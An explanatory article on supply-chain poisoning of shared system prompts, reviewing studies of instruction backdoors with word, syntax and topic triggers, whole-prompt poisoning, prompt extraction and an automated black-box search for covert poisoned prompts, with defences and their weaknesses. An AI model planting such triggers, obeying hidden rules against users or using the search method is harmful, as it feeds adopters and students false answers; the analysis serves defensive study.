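# Malicious system prompts in public prompt repositories: the supply-chain attack and its threat model

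## Shared system prompts and the three parties to an attack

A system prompt is the text that comes before a conversation with a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and sets the model's role and rules. It can be one line or several pages long. Many people copy one from a prompt repository instead of writing their own. The repository can be a public website, a hub for software developers or a collection of files on a code-hosting site.

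A poisoned system prompt is a shared prompt written to make the model act against the interests of whoever adopts it. In conditional poisoning, the prompt works well on almost everything and produces the attacker's answer only on a few chosen questions, so the fault is hard to find by testing the prompt. Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, class this as a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampers with a component the victim takes from outside and doesn't have to break into the victim's own system.

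### How a system prompt reaches the model

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the application sends the model a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The system prompt is near the top of the list. The application resends it with every new question, so a prompt copied into the application once affects every conversation that follows.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, sets out these labels in its October 2025 version. A "system" message comes from OpenAI itself, a "developer" message from whoever built the application, a "user" message from the person typing, and a "tool" message from a program such as a web search. (The names are a little confusing. What most people call a system prompt is OpenAI's developer message.)

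When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one whose label ranks higher. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system messages, then developer messages, then user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer message forbids a maths tutor to give away solutions, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep tutoring and offer a hint. In another, a customer orders a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1. This example shows why businesses need the ranking, since they could not build a product on a model that any customer could reprogram.

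OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a more general reason. Instructions from different sources will conflict, and the company does not want to settle those conflicts by training its own view of what is good for society into the model. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the ranking describes intended behaviour. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*, but the changes listed there do not include the order of authority.

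The application sets each message's role label, and the model has no independent way to learn who wrote the text. If a developer pastes a stranger's words into the developer message, those words outrank anything the user types. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. This assumes that the developer intends the instructions in the developer message, which is false when the developer has unknowingly copied an attacker's text.

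If someone pastes the prompt into an ordinary chat window, it has only user authority, and a later user message can supersede it. This offers limited protection, because under OpenAI's rule the later message has to contradict the prompt, override it or make it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context of the request. An innocent question on the prompt's subject would not normally do any of these.

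A developer message cannot override OpenAI's fixed rules, such as those against helping to build weapons. OpenAI treats truthfulness, however, as a default that explicit instructions can change, so whoever writes the prompt has real influence over whether the model gives a false answer about history. OpenAI's usage policies separately bind developers, but they do not change the order in which the model ranks its instructions.

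### Where people find prompts

FlowGPT is the first repository Pham and Le mention. Li and colleagues (2024) date its launch to February 7, 2023 and report 4.21 million visits in June 2024. Individual users built most of its chatbots. PromptBase is a marketplace for buying and selling prompts. According to *Prompbase*, its listing in G2's software directory, it has over 310,000 prompts for text, image and video models and takes a 20% commission. *Prompting DALL·E for Fun and Profit*, a news item from the year PromptBase launched, reported 50,000 monthly active users and said that sellers' uploads include a description of the prompt's output and the model it is meant for. On Reddit, the prompt-sharing forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius has 835,000 members, according to The Hive Index's *15 Prompt Engineering forum communities*.

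Developers have their own sources of prompts. GitHub hosts collections of prompts from commercial products. Pham and Le used one of these, which includes text from AI agents such as Poke, Qoder and Trae, as a sample of real system prompts. They also name Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, as a place where an attacker could upload a malicious prompt. LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, runs a hub from which a developer's program can fetch a prompt by name. In that case, it's possible that no human at the receiving end reads the prompt.

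In stores for finished chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, users get the chatbot's behaviour but don't see its prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *PRSA* (2025), developed a method for reconstructing hidden prompts from a few inputs and outputs. They tried it on "Math", a GPT Store chatbot with over a million conversations, and found an "Easter egg" that nobody had revealed before. Easter eggs are normally harmless jokes, but this one is an example of behaviour going unreported in a very popular shared prompt.

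The size figures show that an attacker has busy places to publish, but none of them measures how many people run a stranger's text as their system prompt, which is the number that would matter most. The figures come from third parties and count different things (visits, listings, members), and the FlowGPT figure is more than two years old. A good part of PromptBase's stock is for making images, where a conditional false answer has no obvious meaning.

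The prompts shared in these places also differ from those researchers usually test. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) compared prompts that real users wrote with those in academic datasets and found significant differences in length, meaning and topic. The study was about theft, but these differences also mean that a poisoning result on short laboratory prompts may not hold for the long, idiosyncratic ones that people share.

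### The attacker, the platform and the victim

Pham and Le's threat model has three parties, and their own illustration, a prompt called "History Tutor", is a convenient way to follow it. Suppose the prompt makes the model a patient teacher who explains causes, adapts to the student's level and sets short quizzes. It does all this well. Its author wants one exception: when a student asks who won the US presidential election of 2020, the model should name the loser. (The tutor and the election question are both Pham and Le's examples. The rest of the story is hypothetical.)

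Let *f*(*p*, *x*) be model *f*'s answer to question *x* under system prompt *p*. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a false answer for each, and treats all other questions as benign. He needs a single prompt *p* for which *f*(*p*, *x*) is the chosen false answer when *x* is a target question and the correct answer when *x* is benign. The target set has to include many wordings of the election question because he cannot know which one a student will use.

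**The attacker** wants people to adopt the prompt, so he has a strong incentive to make it good. He has black-box access: he can send text to a model and read its replies, as any paying customer can, but he can't see its weights (the numbers it learned in training). He controls the prompt's wording, title and description. After uploading it, he can't choose who copies it, which model they run it on or what they ask, and he may never learn whether anyone took it unless the site shows him a download count.

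The attacker must also choose how to get the false answer. He can write it into the prompt as an explicit instruction, which is simple and fits the way models rank instructions, but anybody who reads the prompt can see it. Or he can look for wording that never mentions the election but still pushes the model into the error. Such a prompt contains nothing incriminating, but it is much harder to write because it has to make the model malfunction in one precise way. Pham and Le study this covert version, and require the prompt to be fluent and to bear little resemblance to the target question.

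**The platform** wants uploads and visitors, and PromptBase also wants commission. It has the full text of each prompt, but not the conversations of people who copy the prompt and use it elsewhere. Its operators can filter, rank and remove uploads, but removal doesn't affect copies already in use. Pham and Le assume that the platform may run standard checks such as a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and so catches gibberish. Such checks depend on a malicious prompt looking suspicious. The platform could instead run the prompt and examine the answers, but it does not know the target question. A reviewer could ask History Tutor a thousand other questions, get decent answers to all of them and approve it.

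**The victim** wants a tutor that works. She can see the whole prompt if she copied the text, but none of it if she uses a finished chatbot from a store. She chooses the prompt and usually the model, and she could read the text and test it before relying on it. She assumes that whoever wrote History Tutor wanted roughly what she wants.

Pham and Le treat the victim as one person who downloads the prompt and then asks the questions, but different people can do these two things. If a teacher copies History Tutor into a study assistant for her class, she adopts the prompt and her students ask the questions. She could have inspected the prompt and probably knows who won the election, but her students have never seen the prompt and may not know it exists. This case seems to me harder to defend against, because the students get the wrong answer and the teacher is the one who could spot it.

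The attacker tests the prompt on his own account until it behaves as he wants, then posts it with an honest description of its teaching style. It passes the platform's filter because it reads as ordinary English. Early users ask about Rome and the Industrial Revolution, which the attack doesn't target, so they get good answers and rate the prompt highly. The teacher sees the ratings, tries a few questions on the French Revolution and installs it. Some weeks later, a student asks about 2020. The model receives the tutor's instructions followed by the question and gives the wrong name in the same confident tone as its other answers, and the student puts that name in an essay.

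Election results are easy to check, so the victim in this example could catch a wrong answer by looking it up. Pham and Le also mention questions about whom to vote for and whether COVID vaccines are safe. A slanted answer about whom to vote for would be hard for anyone to identify as an error.

### What the attacker needs to go right

Four things have to happen: somebody adopts the prompt, the victim fails to notice the fault, the victim's model responds as the attacker's did, and somebody asks the target question. A rough expression for the number of people misled is

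*N* × *a* × *s* × *b*

where *N* is the number of people using the prompt, *a* the share of them who ask the target question, *s* the share of those who get the false answer, and *b* the share who then believe it. With invented figures of 10,000 users, 2% asking, half of those getting the false answer and half of those believing it, the attacker misleads 50 people. The terms multiply, so a value near zero in any one of them sinks the attack.

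The attacker has the most control over *a*. Users are more likely to ask a history tutor about an election than a recipe assistant, so the attacker would match the prompt to the target. However, if the prompt's subject fits the question, a careful adopter might also test the prompt on that question.

Evidence on *N* is thin, for the reasons above. Pham and Le assume, without measuring it, that end users frequently download ready-made prompts.

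They acknowledge that they ran no study with human readers, so their work does not show how often a person would notice something wrong in the text. The "Math" case does not show this either, because users of that chatbot never saw the prompt. Odd spelling is a poor warning sign, they point out, because genuine system prompts also contain mistakes (one from Poke has "recieve"). They also did not test conversations of more than one turn. A student who is surprised by the answer and asks "are you sure?" might get the truth, or the same falsehood with reasons attached.

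The assumption about matching models looks weaker than it did a few years ago, at least for people using ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so an attacker who spent January tuning History Tutor to a quirk of that model would have lost his ChatGPT victims by mid-February. OpenAI then removed the GPT-5.1 models on March 11 and automatically moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models. The model can also change within a day, because since March, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking fall back to a smaller model.

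The February removals did not affect developers whose programs call models through the paid API, and anyone running a downloaded open model can keep using it for as long as they like. PromptBase also helps an attacker by having sellers name the intended model, since buyers will tend to use the one he tuned the prompt for. Pham and Le did not test whether a poisoned prompt keeps working on a different model. I suspect this depends heavily on the attacker's earlier choice, because a false answer that he spelled out in plain words should survive a change of model far better than one that depends on a particular model's blind spot.

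### Jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection

People easily confuse this attack with jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection, which also work through text alone and leave the model's weights and training data untouched. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker, who knowingly writes an input that gets the model past its safety rules and generally has to do so again in the next conversation. The student using History Tutor asks an honest question and is the victim, and a wrong name in a history answer breaks no safety rule that would make the model refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search, which corrupts the agent's long-term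 memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. Such text arrives as data, to which OpenAI gives no authority by default, so training a model to keep data and instructions apart is a sensible defence. That training does not protect against History Tutor, because the victim supplied its text as instructions. Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack for much the same reason, since the usual categories group together attacks that need different defences in different parts of a system.

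## Hidden instructions in plain words: experiments on custom GPTs and system prompts

The simplest way to poison a system prompt is to write the attacker's rule into it as an ordinary sentence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, studied this method with custom GPTs in mind, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by describing in plain language what they should do. OpenAI had counted more than three million custom GPTs by the time the paper came out in February 2024.

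A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Earlier researchers mostly installed backdoors by interfering with a model's training, which takes time, computing power and access to the model. Zhang and colleagues' attacker instead builds a customised chatbot and puts the backdoor in one sentence of its instructions. He keeps the instructions secret, claiming them as his intellectual property, and lets another company plug the chatbot into an application.

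### A rule that fires on a word, a sentence structure or a topic

Most of the experiments used text classification, in which the model reads a passage and picks a label from a fixed list. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the attacker's rule and four worked examples. The researchers tried three kinds of trigger:

- **A word.** The rule assigned a chosen label to any passage containing "cf", a string with no meaning in context. The researchers put "cf" at the start of the test passages.
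- **A sentence structure.** The rule applied to sentences opening with a word such as "when", "if" or "as". Software rephrased the test sentences to fit.
- **A topic.** The rule gave every passage on one subject the same sentiment, so that all world news, for example, came out as negative. The test passages needed no changes, because the subject itself was the trigger.

The five datasets covered sentences from film reviews (SST-2), text messages, news stories, encyclopedia entries and Amazon product reviews, with between 2 and 14 labels to choose from. The six models were LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. For each combination, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on passages without the trigger and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered passages that received the attacker's label. These are the results on SST-2 when "cf"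 was supposed to produce the label "negative":

| Model | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, poisoned prompt | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.967 |
| Mistral | 0.726 | 0.701 | 0.895 |
| Mixtral | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.996 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in the last column, because SST-2 has only two labels.

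The larger commercial models usually followed the rule more reliably than the small open ones. On encyclopedia entries, the sentence-structure rule worked 38% to 59% of the time on LLaMA2 and 85% to 92% of the time on GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which seems right. The attack relies on the model following its instructions, so the training that makes the model useful also makes the attack more effective.

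A topic rule also depends on the model recognising the topic. When the trigger was a legitimate (non-spam) text message, GPT-4 gave the attacker's label only 59% or 69% of the time, depending on the target label. When the trigger was spam, it did so about 96% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the models' difficulty in identifying legitimate messages.

The attack also worked outside classification. An instruction to refuse to translate any text containing "cf" worked every time on GPT-4 and barely changed its translation score (0.454, against 0.456 with a clean prompt). On school maths problems, GPT-4 gave the attacker's preset number for 94% of triggered questions, while Mixtral did so for under 9%.

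The researchers tested whether a rule still works when it makes up a tiny part of the text by placing theirs in prompts of 357 and 1,084 words. GPT-4 followed it every time at both lengths and Claude 3 at least 99% of the time, but in the 1,084-word prompt LLaMA2's rate fell to 48% and Mistral's to 39%. The researchers also added a refusal rule to the published instructions of a real custom GPT called All-around Writer. The rule worked 85% of the time and barely changed the quality of the GPT's summaries.

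### Why an accuracy test misses the rule

Suppose a company tests GPT-4 with the poisoned SST-2 prompt before using it to sort reviews. On the 800 test sentences, the poisoned prompt scores 0.961 and a clean prompt scores 0.960, a difference of about one sentence. The test doesn't reveal that GPT-4 will label even a glowing review "negative" if someone types "cf" in front of it.

The test misses this because none of its inputs contains "cf". Adding a few triggered sentences would barely change the overall accuracy. When a sentence starts with "cf", the model always outputs "negative", which is correct for half of the sentences, so its accuracy on them is about 0.5. Each triggered sentence therefore reduces the expected number of correct answers by about 0.46. Lowering the overall accuracy by one percentage point would take about 17 triggered sentences out of 800, and a drop of that size is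 close to ordinary sampling noise in this test (the standard error is about 0.7 points). A tester who knew the trigger could instead measure accuracy on triggered sentences alone.

Ordinary testing can expose a topic trigger, because ordinary test sets contain ordinary topics. With the rule that labeled all world news negative, GPT-4 scored 0.957 for accuracy on the other news topics and gave the attacker's label to 97% of world stories. Zhang and colleagues left the world stories out of their accuracy figure. If a tester had included all four topics in equal numbers, overall accuracy would have been roughly 0.84, against 0.983 for a clean prompt, and the tester would have noticed the drop.

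A natural trigger is more useful to an attacker because victims will set it off without the attacker's help, but it is also easier to find by accident, especially if it is broad. A trigger that covers a quarter of all news is very broad. But if only one question in a thousand on a history test concerns the 2020 election, a History Tutor poisoned to answer those questions wrongly would score only a tenth of a percentage point lower.

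The sentence-structure rule lowered GPT-4's ordinary accuracy on SST-2 from 0.960 to 0.895 when the target label was "negative", although Zhang and colleagues call the rule's effect on ordinary accuracy negligible in their summary. One possible reason for the drop is that many genuine reviews begin with "as" or "if".

### Two defences and their measured effect

The first defence, meant for the platform, has a language model read a prompt one sentence at a time and flag any that tries to manipulate the output under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 198 real prompts from the GPT Store, with and without the "cf" rule inserted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both found the rule in every poisoned prompt.

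Reading the prompts sentence by sentence made a large difference. When the models judged each prompt as a whole, GPT-4 found 85% of the poisoned prompts and wrongly flagged 25% of the clean ones, even though the test assumed the platform already knew the attacker's rule. When GPT-4 was asked to describe the purpose of the 1,084-word prompt, it did not mention the rule and answered that the text promoted an AI company.

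The sentence-level check still flagged 5.8% of clean prompts with GPT-3.5 and 7.7% with GPT-4. The researchers point out that with three million custom GPTs, 5.8% comes to 174,000 false alarms. If one GPT in a thousand were poisoned (a hypothetical rate), fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be genuine. Some false alarms seem unavoidable because clean prompts contain many conditional rules, and a rule like "If the customer asks about refunds, give the office number" has the same form as a backdoor. The perfect detection score also comes from a single rule with a nonsense trigger. A topic rule written to resemble company policy would probably be harder to detect.

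In the second defence, the victim adds a sentence to each input telling the model to ignore the special instruction and concentrate on the task. This did little against the word trigger on GPT-3.5, where the attack success rate fell from 0.998 to 0.985. It also depends on information that a victim would not normally have. In these experiments, the attacker's rule appeared in the prompt under the heading "Special Instruction", and the defence referred to it by that name. A real attacker would not label the rule so clearly, and a victim who cannot see the prompt would not know what to tell the model to ignore.

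Zhang and colleagues report that this defence worked much better against the topic trigger, lowering the average attack success rate on the five models other than GPT-4 from 0.980 to 0.617. The 0.980 figure is inconsistent with the paper's main results, which give those five models success rates between 0.490 and 0.875, averaging 0.626, for the same dataset, trigger and target label. If 0.626 is the correct starting point, the defence had almost no effect.

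The researchers also tried ONION, an existing tool that looks for out-of-place words in the input. It caught the "cf" trigger in 79% of the SST-2 sentences and at least 96% of the news, encyclopedia and Amazon passages, but in only 25% of the text messages. It never caught the sentence-structure trigger in more than 22% of inputs. ONION can't detect a topic trigger, because nobody has altered the input.

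### Spoiling every answer

Guo and Cai's *System Prompt Poisoning*, first posted in May 2025, studies a less targeted attack, in which the attacker wants bad output on everything users ask. He doesn't know what they will type or which company's model they use, but he can change any part of the system prompt.

The paper divides the attacker's routes to the prompt into active and passive ones. In an active route, he breaks into a system that already has a good prompt and alters it. He might exploit a flaw in the application or in a software library it depends on, or intercept traffic between the developer and the model. In a passive route, he prepares something malicious and waits for people to use it. This could be a chatbot in an app store, a library that tampers with the developer's configuration, or a service shared in an online community with the poisoned prompt already inside. Uploading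 History Tutor to a prompt repository is a passive route. The experiments begin with the bad prompt already in place, so they provide no evidence on how often any of the routes would succeed.

The abstract mentions four attack strategies, while the revised version of the paper compares three:

- **Brute force** puts direct instructions in the prompt that contradict the task.
- **Adaptive ICL** uses wrong worked examples. (ICL is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.)
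- **Adaptive CoT** adds faulty reasoning to the wrong examples. (CoT is chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its steps.)

The revised version tests them on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Of the four models used, only GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

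Brute force sharply reduced accuracy when the application sent each question separately and did not mark the prompt as a system message. The two reasoning models fell from solving 94% and 92% of the mathematics problems to 0.4% and 2.4%, and from about 95% on the programming tasks to 10% and 3%. The non-reasoning models fell from 91% and 78% to 26% and 40% in mathematics, and from 91% and 87% to 20% and 13% in programming. According to the abstract, the attack also works on logical reasoning and language tasks.

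*System Prompt Poisoning* concludes that mathematics suffers more than programming, and speculates that the strict rules of code offer some protection. Mathematics did suffer more in most tests of the reasoning models. But in the non-reasoning models, brute force hurt programming more than mathematics, so the explanation looks doubtful.

Two defenses a user might try did not help. With "let's think step by step" added to the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 1.8% of a selection of mathematics problems right when the poisoned system prompt contained wrong examples, and 2.4% when it contained wrong examples with reasoning. Repeating the original, honest system prompt before every question, with an order to follow it strictly, also left accuracy near zero. The researchers attribute this to the ranking of instructions, since the reminder arrives as a user message and the poisoned instructions have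 the authority of a system prompt.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about as well in separate requests when the poisoned text had no system label. Under the strategy with faulty reasoning, one reasoning model solved 1.8% of the mathematics problems with the label and 2.2% without it. The label mattered more in long conversations, where one non-reasoning model solved 38% with it, 62% without it, and nearly 80% when there was no poisoned text. A user who pastes a shared prompt into an ordinary chat therefore gets some protection because the prompt lacks system authority, but only on some models and only as the conversation goes on.

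The researchers ran these conversations for 500 turns, and the reasoning models showed almost no recovery. This is some evidence that a poisoned prompt can survive a long exchange, which Pham and Le did not test. However, this attack corrupts all of the model's answers, which is different from a student questioning one odd answer from an otherwise excellent tutor.

An attack this strong would be a poor choice for a prompt repository, because anyone who asked a maths assistant three easy questions would see that it was broken, and bad reviews would follow. It better suits the active routes, where the attacker replaces a good prompt after the victim has tested and approved it. For that case, the paper recommends a checksum or cryptographic signature, which shows whether the text has changed since approval. Neither would help the teacher who installs History Tutor, because her copy is exactly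 what its author published.

### A definition that harmless edits satisfy

Guo and Cai also define poisoning formally. In the notation of the previous section, where *f*(*p*, *x*) is the model's answer to question *x* under system prompt *p*, the definition amounts to this: a changed prompt *p*′ is a poisoned version of *p* if

*f*(*p*′, *x*) ≠ *f*(*p*, *x*) for some question *x*.

Suppose a teacher adds "use British spelling" to an honest history prompt. The model now writes "colour" instead of "color", so the definition counts the prompt as poisoned. The definition also counts it as poisoned if she corrects a wrong date, even though the answers improve. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so the same prompt can produce two different answers to one question. Unless the definition holds that randomness constant, it can count a prompt as poisoned when nobody has edited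 it.

It also has trouble with the case that matters most here, because it compares the poisoned prompt with an earlier good one. History Tutor never had a good version, since its author intended the false answer from the start.

Guo and Cai's verbal description of the attacker's goal is too narrow. It requires malicious output on all user inputs, which would exclude the GPT-4 prompt that failed only on "cf". Pham and Le's attacker objective covers this kind of conditional poisoning, as do the two measurements that Zhang and colleagues made. Guo and Cai's formal definition is too broad. A scanner built on it would flag every revision of every prompt, and a survey that used it to count poisoned prompts would mostly count ordinary edits.

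### What has been tested on newer models

Zhang and colleagues' figures are out of date, since all six of their models date from early 2024 or before. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) listed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as the models behind custom GPTs. The results for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash extend the evidence to 2025, but only for the attack that spoils every answer. Neither paper tests a rule with a trigger on a reasoning model or includes a model from 2026.

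*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, a paper listed in Promptfoo's catalogue of research on AI vulnerabilities, examines how the configuration of an AI agent, such as one that sorts email, affects its security. The models it covers include GPT-5.2. The topic is related, but the catalogue entry does not describe a test of planted rules.

The older results give some reason to expect that a plain rule would still work. In 2024, stronger models generally obeyed the rule more, and in 2025, attacks worked more completely on reasoning models than on the others. But a company could train its models to notice when an instruction works against the user, and these experiments can't show whether any company has since done so. Repeating the "cf" test on a current model would be easy.

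### Hidden and readable prompts

Zhang and colleagues could write their rule in plain words under the heading "Special Instruction" because the victim in their scenario never sees the prompt. Someone who downloads History Tutor as text from a prompt repository can read the rule, and needs no technical skill to spot a line that names the wrong election winner.

The person who adopts the prompt does have to read it. Zhang and colleagues cite silent reading speeds of 170 to 280 words a minute to argue that OpenAI could not have people check three million GPTs by hand. At those speeds, their 1,084-word prompt would take about four to six minutes to read, which is not much for a teacher choosing one prompt for her class. She could also have a language model check the text sentence by sentence. False alarms make this impractical for a whole store, but she would only have to decide whether each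 flagged sentence was harmless.

The instructions of custom GPTs can also often be extracted. Wu and colleagues asked the most popular GPTs for their instructions, using prompts designed to get around refusals, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. They also cite a five-month measurement of the top 10,000 GPTs in which nearly 90% of system prompts were exposed. A determined investigator could therefore read many hidden prompts and find a plainly worded rule.

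Few ordinary users would do this, and an attacker can make it harder. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs with added protective wording and found the wording effective against the same extraction attacks. Honest builders would use such wording to protect their work, but it would protect a planted rule equally well. Even when extraction works, the investigator gets the text from the chatbot under suspicion and can't easily tell whether it is complete.

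In a repository, an attacker might try to get past a reader by leaving out the rule and planting wrong worked examples. A mistake in a worked solution looks like carelessness, and the reader has to check the maths to find it. The results so far suggest that wrong examples are much better at causing general damage than at producing one chosen error. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, they ruined accuracy in general, which a quick trial would reveal. Zhang and colleagues tried to install the "cf" trigger on SST-2 through examples alone, with two poisoned and two clean. All six models gave the attacker's label between 40% and 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would, whereas the explicit rule had produced it at least 89% of the time on the same task. The two papers used different tasks and models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the difficulty that Pham and Le tried to overcome by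 searching for prompts that a person can read without finding any rule.

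## How an attacker with only API access searches for a poisoned prompt

Nobody can tell by reading a prompt which harmless-looking phrase will make a model get one particular question wrong. An attacker who wants to leave the rule out of History Tutor has to find the wording by experiment. In *CAIN*, an early version of the *PARASITE* paper, Pham and Le (2025) described a way to automate these experiments. They later renamed the method PARASITE too.

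### What an API gives and what it withholds

Companies sell access to their models through an API, which takes text from a customer's program and returns the model's reply. The customer writes the system prompt, so an attacker can put any text there, ask a question, then change a word and ask again until his budget runs out. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token (a word or piece of a word).

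An attacker with only API access can't see the model's weights, training data or gradients. Gradients are calculated from the weights and estimate, for every part of the input at once, which small changes would make a chosen answer more likely. GCG, a jailbreaking method from 2023, uses them to choose its edits. Without gradients, the attacker can get similar information about one edit at a time by making the edit, repeating his questions and checking whether the answers moved the way he wants. To learn which words matter in a 100-word prompt, he needs about 100 rounds of questions. This is slower than using gradients but still practical, because each round costs little money. He doesn't need the training data either, since he can find out what information the model has by questioning it.

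### Two objectives and two limits

Pham and Le combine the attacker's two objectives, his own answer on target questions and correct answers on benign ones, in a single number called the loss, which the search tries to make as low as possible. They build it from cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. CE is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give that answer, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In simplified notation, with each term averaged over the relevant questions, the loss is

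*L* = CE(false answer, target questions) − CE(correct answer, target questions) + CE(correct answer, benign questions)

For History Tutor, a lower loss means the model is more likely to name the loser of the 2020 election, less likely to name the winner, or more likely to answer questions about Rome correctly. Pham and Le also study an untargeted version, in which any wrong answer counts as a success, so the loss omits the term for the false answer.

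The formula can reward an edit that damages benign answers, because the term being subtracted can grow without limit. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 0.01% on the target question and from 90% to 30% on benign questions. In the untargeted version, the change on the target question lowers the loss by about 4.6, while the change on benign questions raises it by only 1.1. The total loss falls even though the edit has made the tutor much worse for everyone. PARASITE needs a separate check on benign answers to catch this.

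To stay inconspicuous, the prompt must be fluent and bear little resemblance to the target question. Pham and Le's formula caps the similarity between prompt and question, but their search doesn't enforce the cap. They left it out because their candidate prompts hardly ever revealed anything about the target, and they measured similarity afterwards instead. The loss has no term for fluency either, so the method relies on a language model to write readable prompts.

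### Rewriting whole prompts

The search begins with a harmless prompt for answering general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites it in a loop, which Pham and Le adapted from a published tool for improving ordinary prompts. In each round, the program scores the current prompt on both sets of questions, and GPT-4o-mini analyses the benign questions that were answered incorrectly. It then uses that analysis and the scores of earlier prompts to write a new one. After three rounds, the program keeps the prompt with the best score.

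The analysis covers only mistakes on benign questions, so the rewriting model appears to be doing ordinary prompt repair. It receives information about the target only through the score, which probably explains why the candidates so rarely resemble the target question.

The score is the average F1 on benign questions minus the average F1 on target questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference is "Joe Biden" and the model answers "Biden", F1 is 0.67. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every answer scores either 1 or 0, and that the attacker uses 20 benign questions and 10 wordings of the target question. These are four invented results:

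| Prompt | Benign answers right | Target answers wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 17 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0.85 − 1.00 = −0.15 |
| Selective | 16 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Clumsy | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 − 0.00 = 0.50 |
| Useless | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 − 0.00 = 0.00 |

The attacker wants the selective prompt, which loses one benign answer and gains seven false ones. But the clumsy prompt scores the same, although any user would soon notice a tutor that gets half its answers wrong, and the useless prompt scores higher than the clean one.

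Pham and Le's actual benign set has 10 questions that the model originally answered correctly and 10 that it got wrong, so a clean prompt would start near 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50. This mixture can also hide damage, because the benign score stays the same if a new prompt makes two right answers wrong and two wrong answers right.

Scoring answers by word overlap also adds some noise. The correct answer "Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump in November 2020" gets an F1 of only 0.4 against the reference "Joe Biden", because most of its words aren't in the reference. A prompt could therefore improve its score by making the model wordier on the target question, without making it say anything false.

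Three rounds produce only a few candidates. Pham and Le expect the result to be partly malicious, and they consider rewriting alone inefficient because the number of possible sentences is unlimited.

### Changing one word at a time

To find the most influential words, the program next removes each word in turn and measures how much the combined loss changes. It then tries several small alterations to those words and keeps an alteration only if it lowers the loss.

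The search ends when it has changed a set number of words or when the prompt passes a success test. To pass, the prompt must make the model fail on enough wordings of the target question and still get at least seven benign answers right. The loss formula needs this check, but the threshold is lenient. The model originally answered ten of the 20 benign questions correctly, so it can get three fewer right and still pass. An attacker who depends on good reviews would want a stricter threshold and would probably have to search longer to meet it.

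This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the best step available at each point. It can miss two changes that work only in combination, because neither lowers the loss by itself. Testing every pair would find them, but a 100-word prompt has 4,950 pairs of words, each with many possible alterations.

The edits also make the text less fluent. GPT-4o-mini writes smooth prose, but the edited versions that Pham and Le publish contain misspellings and strange word choices. The loss doesn't penalise awkward text, so the search accepts an awkward edit whenever it helps the attack.

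### Why jailbreaking is easier to search for

A model under a jailbreaking attack either refuses or complies, and the opening words of its reply usually show which. Many harmful requests trigger the same refusal behaviour, so a prompt edit that weakens it often helps with several of them. The attacker can therefore tell from the replies whether his edits are making the model more likely to comply.

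Pham and Le call their problem a blind search. A model can be wrong about an election in countless ways, and few of the edits that cause an error leave its other answers unchanged. Answers to related questions are especially hard to keep correct. Pham and Le point out that an attack on "Are COVID vaccines safe?" implicitly works on "Are vaccines safe?" too. Similarly, a History Tutor tuned to give wrong answers about the 2020 election might also give wrong answers about the 2016 election, which gives a careful teacher another chance to catch the problem.

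This argument fits the untargeted version best. An attacker who wants the model to give one particular name can tell which changes to the prompt bring him closer to it, and most of his difficulty comes from preserving the benign answers. Unlike a jailbreaker, he also has no refusal to overcome.

### The $2 estimate

Pham and Le estimate the cost at about $2 per target question, with $0.003 for the rewriting stage and $1.99 for the word changes. They don't report the number of calls to the model, but their set-up implies that it is large. Testing one version of a prompt on 20 benign questions and 11 wordings of the target (the original and ten paraphrases) takes 31 calls. Testing a 100-word prompt with each word removed in turn therefore takes 3,100 calls, before the program tries any alterations.

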